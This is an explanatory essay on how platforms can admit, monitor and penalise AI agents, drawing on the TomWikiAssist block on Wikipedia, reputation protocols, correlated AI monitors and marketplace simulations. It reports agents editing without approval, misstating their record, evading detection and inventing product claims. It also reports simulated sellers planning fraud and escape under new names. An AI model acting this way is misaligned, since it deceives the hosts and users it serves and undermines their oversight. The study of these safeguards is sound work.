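In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account was an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude and on OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on Moltbook. It created several new articles, including ones on Long Bets and Constitutional AI, a method of training models. Nobody had applied for approval for it. The agent also broke a November 2025 guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against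 using language models to write new articles from scratch.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. ForkLog reports that an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first and asked the account about it. The agent immediately admitted to being an AI, then disclosed this on its user page. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features and stop it from responding, and the agent stopped replying. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

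A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked there what the agent was for, and it replied at length and named its operator. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. That editor later searched the public history of the agent's code and, according to The Wikipedian, found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent had therefore changed within days, under the same account name and without notice to Wikipedia.

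The agent next posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. It could not file the complaint formally while blocked, so it asked others to file it. An administrator then removed its access to the discussion page as well.

On 12 March the agent gave its own account of the block in a blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The agent called the block fair but objected that editors had asked who ran it and had barely discussed its edits. It also argued that Wikipedia's procedures assume a person who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next.

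The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He said Wikipedia lacked articles on important subjects and he had thought the agent could add them. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog is poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted. In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised at how upset some people were.

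### The guideline of 20 March

Editors had been debating how to protect Wikipedia from AI agents since mid-February, before anyone noticed TomWikiAssist. On 20 March they adopted Lebleu's proposal for a broader rule on AI-written text. Quartz, citing 404 Media and The Verge, gives the vote as 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says more than 40 editors took part. The Wikimedia Foundation described the result as a consensus decision by volunteers.

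Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance. Within a week, editors narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes.

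The guideline applies to text, whoever submits it, so a person who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot breaks it. An agent that only repairs broken links does not, but it still needs approval as a bot. Under a separate rule for discussion pages, editors may close a new topic in a formal debate if no human is willing to put the argument in their own words, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. The March guideline covers only the English Wikipedia. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that the Spanish edition already had its own ban.

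Detection remains the weak point. Some people write like AI models, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for a sanction.

### Accurate edits and hidden agents

The guideline's stated reason for the ban is that text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, such as those on verifiability and original research. The volume of such text added to the pressure for a stricter rule. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person could, even one using AI. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Opinion had moved quickly, and Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, report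 Lebleu's view that cautious optimists had become worried.

TomWikiAssist objected that its edits cited verifiable sources and that editors removed it over procedure. An editor quoted in the bot policy had already answered this kind of objection by comparing approval to a driving licence, since people who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well. The host needs to know who will repair any damage before the damage occurs, and it can't learn that from a good first edit.

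It is hard to tell how good the edits were. The Wikipedian called the Long Bets article competent, though not good enough to satisfy an expert. The agent's own statements are unreliable. Gizmodo quotes the agent as writing that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its first edits to the week volunteers caught it.

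Wikipedia will certainly lose some accurate work under the rules it has since adopted. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if, for example, the account is blocked for AI use and has had time to appeal. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone who checks the material and its sources may restore it, and then takes responsibility for it.

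Whether that is wasteful depends on how much of the material is sound. Suppose an agent has written 100 articles, each takes an hour to check, and a volunteer needs three hours to write one from scratch. If 90 of the articles are sound, 100 hours yields 90 articles when spent on checking and 33 when spent on writing, so removing them all unread would be wasteful. If only 20 are sound, the volunteers would do better to write their own. These figures leave out any errors that checkers miss and any reluctance to check an agent's work rather than write. Many volunteers joined to write an encyclopedia, and they may leave if the job becomes checking what agents wrote.

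More seriously, a ban may favour agents that hide. TomWikiAssist admitted what it was and answered questions, but was blocked indefinitely. According to ForkLog, Lebleu said that editors had been lucky with this agent because others have an interest in concealing themselves. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguised its origin. An administrator blocked it too. TomWikiAssist seems to have gained nothing by being open, although it first admitted what it was only after volunteers had spotted its writing.

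Suppose an operator that hides its agent has a 60% chance of escaping detection, and the only penalty is removal. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the chance of approval is above 60%. If a detected operator also loses as much as it had hoped to gain, for instance because its other accounts are closed, hiding is worth on average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of that gain, and a 20% chance of approval matches it. A host that wants disclosure can therefore approve more agents, detect more of the hidden ones or penalise concealment more heavily than an honest failure to apply.

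An agent that writes articles now has practically no chance of approval on the English Wikipedia, so penalties can persuade its operator to stay away but not to disclose it. Keeping such operators away is a reasonable aim for editors who don't want these articles at all. For tasks that editors do want, such as repairing links, the approval procedure still gives operators a reason to disclose their agents. Another host might also accept drafts from disclosed agents in a separate area, hidden from readers until a person approves them. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests something similar for mass-produced pages.

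### Code projects and vouching

Open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, have the same shortage of reviewers. Before a person reads a proposed change, called a pull request, automated tests usually check whether it breaks the program. These tests are already in place, but they are a weak entry test for AI agents. When OpenStreetMap developers discussed how to handle careless AI contributions to their mapping site, Norman (2026) reviewed the data and found that most AI pull requests passed (*How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*). An agent can often run such tests itself and revise its code until it passes. The tests also don't show whether anybody wanted the change or whether the contributor will answer questions about it.

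Norman also doubted that written rules would help much, because the people who make the least effort are unlikely to read them. Some projects publish rules anyway and rely on later penalties. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* allows contributors to use language models, encourages them to disclose it and warns that the project may ban people who repeatedly break the rules. This keeps entry easy for honest newcomers, but reviewers have to read the bad contributions before they can act on them.

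Under a vouching procedure, a project checks the contributor before the code. It could refuse pull requests from strangers until an existing member recommends them. Alanya's fishery, which newcomers entered through an apprenticeship, worked partly this way. A sponsor knows things that a test can't measure, such as whether the newcomer answers messages and repairs mistakes. Because this knowledge is about a person, it makes more sense to vouch for operators than for agents, which may run on a different model next month.

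As Douceur's work implies, one dishonest member can vouch for any number of false identities, and limits on recommendations only slow this down. If every account may recommend two others each month, one dishonest operator can have three accounts after a month, nine after two months and 729 after six. A public record of who recommended whom would help, because a project that caught one account could examine the others linked to it by recommendations. The project would still have to examine each account individually, since an honest newcomer may have had a dishonest sponsor.

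The project could also penalise sponsors, for example by revoking their membership when someone they recommended is expelled. Sponsors would then choose carefully, perhaps too much so. Suppose the project wrongly expels 2% of honest newcomers. A member who recommends ten honest people then has an 18% chance of losing membership. Many members would therefore recommend only close friends, which would shut out capable people who know nobody in the project. Suspending a sponsor's right to recommend others for a few months would be more proportionate. Even then, a student in a country with few contributors might find it harder to get a recommendation than to pass a test.

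### Paying for entry with work

A newcomer without money or contacts may still be able to contribute work. MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal for AI agents, requires such contributions before it considers their papers. Operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews or make editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. A paper that needs more evaluation requires more credits. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes this rule as part of a wider proposal for governing groups of agents.

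The credit rule addresses a form of free-riding that AI makes worse. Every paper creates work for reviewers, but scientists gain more from publishing than from reviewing. The effort of producing a paper limits how many people submit, and many people review out of professional custom. An agent can write papers quickly and has no such custom. The rule requires operators that want to submit more papers to supply more reviewing. This follows Ostrom's principle that benefits should be in proportion to contributions, which the field studies supported well.

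Törnberg warns that credits may encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and create barriers to entry. Superficial reviewing is probably the hardest of these to prevent. A review takes a human scientist hours, so requiring three discourages frivolous submissions even if the reviews are mediocre. But an agent can write a thousand plausible reviews overnight, so credits screen out very few frivolous submissions from agents unless the journal can tell a good review from a bad one.

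Törnberg suggests that reviewers should also review the reviews, which adds to the work. If each paper needs three reviews, and other reviewers check a third of all reviews, including the checks themselves, each paper requires 3 + 1 + 1/3 + …, or 4.5 reviews in total. Checking every review would never end, so the journal can check only a sample. It can make the sample more useful by planting known errors in some papers and seeing which reviewers find them.

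Collusion is easier to limit when a journal can identify who runs each agent. MoltJournal holds persistent operators accountable and records which model produced each contribution. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. This stops an operator from openly reviewing its own papers, but two operators can still agree to approve each other's work, and agents on the same model may overlook the same mistake without colluding. Törnberg, who designed and runs the journal, presents it as an illustration of the proposal and reports no results on whether the credits improve reviewing.

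Such a journal must also decide how newcomers get their first credits. When it opens, there are no papers to review, so nobody can earn the right to submit one. The journal could give every new operator enough credits for one paper, but an operator with 100 names would then get 100 free submissions. It could instead lend the credits and withhold publication until the operator has done the reviewing it owes. Newcomers would then need neither saved credits nor a sponsor. If an operator never did the reviewing, its paper would not be published, but the reviewers would already have spent their time on it.

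## Monitoring the agents and the state of the resource

An entry test or trial period only shows how an agent behaved before it had full rights, so the host has to keep watching it afterwards. Under Ostrom's fourth principle, monitors should watch both the users and the resource. A forest guard can catch everyone who cuts wood without permission and still miss that the forest is shrinking because the village allows too much cutting. Similarly, every agent on an encyclopedia might follow the rules while the articles get worse.

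### Action logs

A host's servers can record every request an agent makes. When one agent asks another to do something, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging both agents' identities, the task, the permissions used, the time, the outcome and a reference number for the larger job. If a file disappears after a chain of three requests, the host can use that number to trace the deletion back to the agent that started the chain.

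Many logs are less useful for settling disputes because developers designed them to find software faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a log may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) would also have an agent record the circumstances of each decision, the options it considered and the results. Most of this information is on the operator's computers, so the host has to ask for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers to build the logging, the organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents to keep their records consistent.

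An agent's own log needs to be checked against records kept by someone else. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and the mail server shows that the email went out. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation.

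Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered a log, but not whether the agent recorded everything. If an agent makes 1,000 edits and logs 990, all 990 entries can have valid signatures. The host can find the other ten by comparing the log with its server's records. If a record needed to check a claim is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable rather than resolve it in the operator's favor.

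The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a host still has to specify them in its own conditions of entry. The host should also limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them, because they can contain customers' messages and passwords.

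### Samples and complaints

A log shows that an agent changed an article, but somebody usually has to read the change to know whether it is correct. If an encyclopedia receives 100,000 agent edits a day, checking one day's edits at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would take 20 hours. If 12 of those are wrong, the error rate for the day's edits is about 3%, give or take 1.7 percentage points.

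This sample is good for measuring the overall error rate but poor for catching a particular offender. If one agent made 50 of the day's edits, the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The host therefore also needs targeted checks, for instance on new agents and agents whose behaviour suddenly changes. It should leave the results of these checks out of the error rate, because they will turn up more errors than a random sample would.

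Members can report problems too, as the fishers of Alanya did when they found someone in their spot. But some complaints are mistaken, and a host often can't check them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace with this problem. AI agents wrote the product listings and, under competitive pressure, invented features in 63% to 80% of them despite instructions to be honest. The host saw only buyers' complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers.

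Deducting points for every complaint would punish honest sellers for these mistakes. Yang and colleagues instead ignore complaints up to a threshold τ. If the share of buyers who complain, D, exceeds τ, the seller's score falls by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

where r is the seller's current score, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In their simulation τ was about 7.5%, so a seller with 6% complaints lost nothing, while one with 15% lost points for the 7.5 percentage points above the threshold. The value of λ was about 3.6, which means that the same complaints cost a seller with a perfect score 4.6 times as much as one with a score of zero. The reasoning is that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each complaint about them probably stands for more deception.

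This rule protected buyers and honest sellers better than the alternatives it was compared with, on all four AI models tested. But Yang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how much less buyers complain about trusted sellers. Their method of finding the threshold also works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which may not be true in a marketplace where most listings contain made-up claims.

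### Measures of the resource

Server load is the easiest part of the resource to measure. A host can track requests per second and page load times, and see what share of each comes from agents.

The review backlog can grow even if no agent breaks a rule. If volunteers can check 480 edits a day and agents submit 600, the backlog grows by 120 a day. After 30 days, 3,600 edits are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half days. A host that watches the backlog can lower the daily limit on submissions before volunteers give up.

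In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling reports that poor AI-written pull requests have increased across the more than 300 open-source projects he manages. GitHub, which hosts many such projects, now lets them switch off pull requests entirely. This protects reviewers' time but turns away every human newcomer with a useful change.

The maintainers of a single project may not see enough of an agent's activity to notice a problem. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun, which joined GitHub on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. Most projects would have received only one, which is not unusual. GitHub could see all 103, so it was much better placed to ask whether anybody was supervising the agent.

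Content quality is harder to measure than load or backlog, because false statements can look like true ones. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that could reload a stored memory in later sessions. Three false entries stayed in that memory until an audit because they were plausible. Nobody had counted the other entries, so the error rate is unknown.

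Cuadros and colleagues recommend recording who wrote each entry, what evidence supports it, who approved it and which earlier entry it replaces. A correction should leave the false entry visible and mark it as replaced. If other entries list their sources, the host can find those that relied on the false entry. These records help repair errors more than prevent them, and the group had another case of fabrication after introducing them.

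### Who monitors and who pays

The volunteers who caught TomWikiAssist used the resource themselves, as did the monitors in many of the successful field cases. A marketplace's employees have better access to its logs, but they answer to its owner, who may care more about sales than about sellers' losses. Operators can monitor their own agents most easily, but they also have the most reason to overlook a profitable violation.

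Someone also has to pay for the checks. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each check, a check costs $1. Checking 5% of all actions then costs 5 cents per action, and an operator whose agents make 1,000 edits a day would owe $50 a day. Charging operators this way follows Ostrom's principle that costs should be proportional to benefits, although a host may want to exempt students and others who make only a few edits.

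The fee should go into a common fund, because a monitor whose income depends on a particular operator has reason to find few violations. Paying a bonus for each violation would give the monitor reason to find too many. A host could make monitors answer to the users by letting members elect or dismiss them, publishing their results and having a second person recheck some of their decisions.

### From a record to a score

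A host with thousands of agents can't read every agent's history before each decision, so it may condense the history into a reputation score. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, sets out a detailed way to do this for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review. Each agent has two numbers, a and b, which both start at 1. The protocol adds to a when the group accepts the agent's contribution or when the agent votes with the final decision. It adds to b when the group rejects a contribution, when the agent votes against the final decision or when it receives a penalty. The score is

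a / (a + b)

so a new agent starts at 1/2, or 0.5. After eight good outcomes and two bad ones, a is 9, b is 3 and the score is 9/12, or 0.75. After 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, the score is 81/102, or about 0.79. These scores are close, but the second has ten times as much evidence behind it and will change less with the next outcome.

Old evidence loses weight. Johnson's simulation reduces both numbers by about 1% for each round an agent is inactive. If the agent with 9 and 3 is away for 100 rounds, they fall to about 3.3 and 1.1. The score is still 0.75, but one more bad outcome would lower it to 0.61, compared with 0.69 without the reduction. An agent therefore can't rely on an old record indefinitely, which is useful if the operator may have replaced the model in the meantime.

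The protocol also uses an existing method, EigenTrust, to account for who trusts whom. Each agent divides its trust among the agents whose judgments have agreed with its own. If agent A has three such agreements with B and one with C, it gives B 75% of its trust and C 25%. The method then repeatedly passes trust along these links, so trust from a well-trusted agent counts for more. In each round, some trust also returns to a few agents that administrators have endorsed. Five fake accounts gain nothing by trusting only one another unless someone outside the group trusts one of them.

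An agent's voting weight combines its own score with this wider trust, within upper and lower limits. Johnson does not recommend particular proportions. An individual score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but EigenTrust divides a total of 1 among all agents, so 100 agents average 0.01 each. Unless the host rescales the trust values, they will have almost no effect on the voting weight.

Newcomers have the minimum weight and can't review others' work. Their own work goes to a separate queue for closer checking. Once they have enough interactions and a good enough score, they can review. With a higher score, they can also challenge accepted entries. Johnson concedes that many easily created identities could still outweigh the trusted agents, so the tiers work only if the host also limits how many identities an operator can have.

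In a formal vote, each reviewer approves, rejects or abstains, and nobody sees the other votes until voting ends. The protocol adds the weights of reviewers who approve and subtracts the weights of those who reject. In Johnson's simulation, an entry passed at 0.6 or more and failed at −0.3 or less. If three reviewers with a weight of 0.3 each approve an entry and two with a weight of 0.75 each reject it, the total is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, so the entry fails even though most reviewers approved it.

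### The protocol in simulation

Johnson tested the protocol on 100 simulated agents of seven types. Honest agents judged each entry on its quality, lazy ones approved everything, malicious ones manipulated votes, and broken ones failed now and then. Strategic agents exploited the rules, sycophants copied the voter with the highest reputation, and adaptive agents built trust before abusing it. Honest agents made up 40% of the population under moderate adversity and 25% under stress. Half of the 1,000 entries in each run were good.

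The main measure was precision, the share of accepted entries that were good. Each figure is an average of 30 runs.

| Procedure | Moderate adversity | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Protocol without reputation scores | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Protocol with votes visible during voting | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Hiding the votes mattered most. When votes were not hidden, precision fell by more than eight percentage points in both settings, and the protocol did worse than a simple majority vote. Reputation scores added about three points under moderate adversity and seven under stress. Discussion before voting made no measurable difference, although Johnson modelled it only as a small improvement in accuracy.

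Johnson, who designed the protocol, tested it in a simulation with programmed agents rather than real AI models. The benefit of hidden votes depends on how often agents copy one another, which Johnson set in advance. The protocol's penalties remain untested, since Johnson reports that they were never used, although the results tables list agents wrongly penalised. Even with the full protocol, nearly one in five of the entries accepted under stress were weak.

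Johnson also applied the protocol to 1,670 notes from Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. Overall, the protocol matched the system's final decisions about as often as a majority vote did (98.9% against 99.1%). It did better than the majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) but worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). Scores may therefore be most useful for obscure articles that few reviewers see.

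### Monitors that share the agents' mistakes

Because people can check only a small share of agents' work, many hosts will use AI models as monitors. A panel of different models may be little better than a single model if they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for forecasters, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

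All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. A host that accepted the unanimous answers would miss those 29 errors and still have to pay people to read the other 681 items. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so a panel of models may do better on simpler checks, such as whether an edit is advertising.

Other tests found similar overlap in models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or instructions did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

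Using better models may not make their checks more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors, even across companies. When one model graded another, it often marked a wrong answer as correct because it had made the same mistake. A host can get more independent evidence from a different kind of check, such as software that confirms that a cited page exists or a person who reads the page.

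### Scores that reward conformity

Johnson's score rises when an agent votes with the group, whether or not the group is right. Suppose four of five reviewers run on the same model and share a misconception that the fifth does not have. After ten votes on that subject, each of the four has a score of 11/12 (0.92), and the fifth has 1/12 (0.08). The mistaken group therefore gains power, and any agent that adapts to its score learns to vote with the majority.

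The protocol partly corrects for this. If the group later withdraws an entry, everyone who approved it loses points, and whoever successfully challenged it gains some. But someone has to notice the error first, and by then the reviewer who knew better may have too low a score to file a challenge. Hosts could instead base part of the score on how well reviewers catch planted errors, like those suggested earlier for MoltJournal.

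Scores also give little information about honest mistakes. A language model can invent a fact and a source for it without any intent to deceive, even if its operator has followed every rule. Johnson acknowledges that the protocol can't detect this from an agent's conduct. If other agents cite the false entry, it may come to look well supported. Only checks on the content, such as the audit that found the three false memories, will catch such errors.

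### Reputations for sale

A good score is worth money, so people will try to fake it. Xiong and colleagues found that in the blockchain registry of agents described earlier, at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The registry calculates a simple average and barely limits the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

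Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and most agents in the registry had so few ratings that one was enough. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median (the middle rating) instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. They also suggest treating reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source as one.

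A genuine record can be misused too. The agent Kai Gritun had pull requests accepted, and TechNadu reports that it then cited them as proof of competence in emails offering its paid services to project maintainers. The pull requests showed that it could write acceptable code, but not that it could be trusted with a company's passwords.

The owner of a good record may also use it to commit one large fraud. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either continue to work honestly or take part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again. The model distinguishes how good a score is from how long a record supports it. Improving either attracts more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

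An agent that earns $100 a month might hold $5,000 of its customers' money. If it can return under a new name and rebuild its business in six months, stealing the money costs it about $600 in lost income. The theft is profitable unless the host caps the agent's holdings at about $600 or requires a deposit to cover the rest. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits can also affect how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

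Such a theft would barely lower a score that counts every transaction equally. After 999 honest sales of $5 and one theft of $5,000, Johnson's formula gives 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. If the host counts dollars instead of sales, the score falls to about 0.5. But it falls only after the money has gone, so limits on what an agent can handle matter more than the score.

AI agents can work out such strategies without instructions to cheat. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace with agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as buyers and sellers. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad reputation would no longer matter, and about 63% planned to escape a bad record by re-entering the market. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas,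 but the sellers did cheat, making an average of 46 fraudulent sales per run.

In a second version, sellers could put down a deposit on a product's advertised quality, which went to any buyer who proved the claim false. Fraudulent sales fell to 14 per run, and both buyers and honest trade did better. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a poor one, but lost $8 after a successful challenge. On those figures, fraud on a product with a deposit earns less than honest selling once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. The deposits worked less well when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war.

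### How a host can judge its own system

The number of agents a host reports banning shows that its monitors are active, but not that their judgments are correct. A few other measures are more informative.

| Measure | How to estimate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents excluded | A person re-examines a random sample of exclusions | Appeals alone miss operators who gave up |
| Harm let through | People check a random sample of accepted work and estimate the damage | Checkers may overlook the same errors as the monitors |
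| Time to containment | Hours from an agent's first harmful act until the host stops it | It leaves out violations nobody found |
| Review delay | Items waiting, divided by the number reviewers can check in a day | It also falls when reviewers become careless |
| Cost of monitoring | Staff and volunteer hours per 1,000 accepted contributions | Volunteers' hours may go unrecorded |

If a host excludes 200 agents, re-examines 50 of them at random and finds that 10 did nothing wrong, about 40 of the 200 exclusions were probably mistakes. To estimate how many violations its monitors miss, the host can run test agents that break rules in harmless ways. If the monitors catch 30 of 40 test violations, they probably catch about 75% of real ones, so if they have recorded 60 real violations, there were probably about 80 in total. This works only if the test violations are about as hard to spot as real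 ones.

Because agents act quickly, the time a host takes to stop a faulty one is especially important. An agent making one bad edit a minute leaves volunteers 360 edits to repair if the host takes six hours to stop it, and ten if the host takes ten minutes. The host should record separately how long it took to notice the problem and how long it then took to act, since better monitoring can shorten only the first delay.

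Stricter monitoring usually lets through less harm but excludes more honest agents, so a host should publish figures for both over the same period. In their simulation, Yang and colleagues added the share of buyers misled by false listings to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. A real host may want to weight the two differently, depending on how much damage a harmful agent could do in its environment.

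## Designing a scale of penalties

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could penalize a driverless-car company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it did so to just two companies. In August 2023, cars run by one of them, Cruise, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to ban Cruise outright, so the two agreed that Cruise would voluntarily halve its fleet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that new rules have since added intermediate penalties. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human driver in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

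The evidence that graduated penalties work better than flat ones among people is thin, but a platform that hosts AI agents has other reasons to want penalties between a warning and a ban. Its monitors make mistakes, and some of the agents they flag are malfunctioning rather than dishonest.

### What a penalty is for

A penalty can deter the operator, contain the harm or repair it, but a penalty that does one of these may not do the others. For example, an agent might make one bad edit a minute for six hours. If the host keeps the operator's $170 deposit, the operator has a reason to be more careful, but the agent can keep editing. Suspending the agent prevents further edits but leaves the 360 bad ones in place. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, checking and undoing them costs $360, more than twice the deposit. The agent also needs to be fixed, or it will make the same bad edits when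 it returns.

Deterrence depends on what the operator expects to lose, as the earlier formula showed, but containment works even if the operator never reads its messages. Wikipedia puts containment first. Its *Administrators' guide/Blocking* tells administrators to block accounts to protect the encyclopedia, not to punish anyone.

### The steps

The scale below would suit an online marketplace. The periods are illustrative.

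| Step | What triggers it | How long it lasts | How the agent regains its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A first minor violation | Six months on the record | The notice lapses if the operator corrects the error and no other violation follows |
| Slower access | A second minor violation within six months, or traffic that strains the servers | At least two weeks | Reviewers check 100 of its actions and find no violation |
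| Loss of a particular right | Misuse of that right, such as posting fake reviews | At least a month | The operator explains the fix, and the agent passes a test of that task |
| Quarantine | Signs that the agent is broken or that an attacker controls it | At most two weeks | The operator reports the cause, and the repaired agent passes a test |
| Suspension | A third violation within six months, or credible evidence of a grave act | A month for repeated violations, or three days for a suspected grave act while a person reviews it | The operator repairs the damage, and the agent returns on probation |
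| Forfeited deposit | A deliberate violation, or an operator's refusal to repair damage | Permanently | The operator pays a new deposit |
| Expulsion | A deliberate grave act, a violation soon after a suspension, or an attempt to escape a penalty under a new name | At least a year | The operator applies again and starts on probation |

An agent does not have to pass through every step. Quarantine does not count as a violation. The host can combine a forfeited deposit with a suspension or an expulsion.

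Slower access is a mild penalty that makes monitoring much easier. If the host slows an agent from one edit a minute to one every ten minutes, its daily edits fall from 1,440 to 144, which one volunteer can check in about seven hours. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes limiting the speed of agents by default if they have not identified themselves, and blocking agents only for malicious behaviour.

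A speed limit does little when nobody is watching or when a single act can cause serious damage. A cap on the total number of actions still limits the damage when nobody is watching. In 2008 an editor on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page described waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. The editor suggested limiting bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits, which would still have allowed 600 in that time. Another editor replied that trials usually cap the total at 50 or 100 edits.

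Taking away a particular right is more precise. An agent that posts fake reviews can lose the right to post but still buy things for its customer, who may have done nothing wrong. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list other rights a host might withdraw, such as access to certain tools, shared memory or channels to other agents. They also suggest that penalties could increase with the host's confidence in its finding and the number of violations.

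### Agents that do not remember

A suspension does not change an agent's model or instructions, and some agents keep no record of it. If such an agent posts about one false listing a week, a 30-day suspension prevents about four. The agent will then resume at the same rate unless the operator has changed something.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reach a similar conclusion about a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems. Ordinary deterrence requires an offender who anticipates punishment, and they found no equivalent in these incidents. The agents suffered no consequences, but developers, their partners and the victims did. They conclude that correcting an agent is the duty of whoever controls the conditions it works under.

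The host can at least give the agent information about its penalty. Johnson's protocol for knowledge bases lets agents and operators look up their current status. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, went further and put a status notice into each agent's prompt every round. In their experiment, two AI agents ran competing firms and chose how much of two products to make each round. They could weaken competition by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. A program checked for signs of this and responded with a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally a suspension, for example of five rounds. Once the market had recovered, firms could earn credits towards lower fines.

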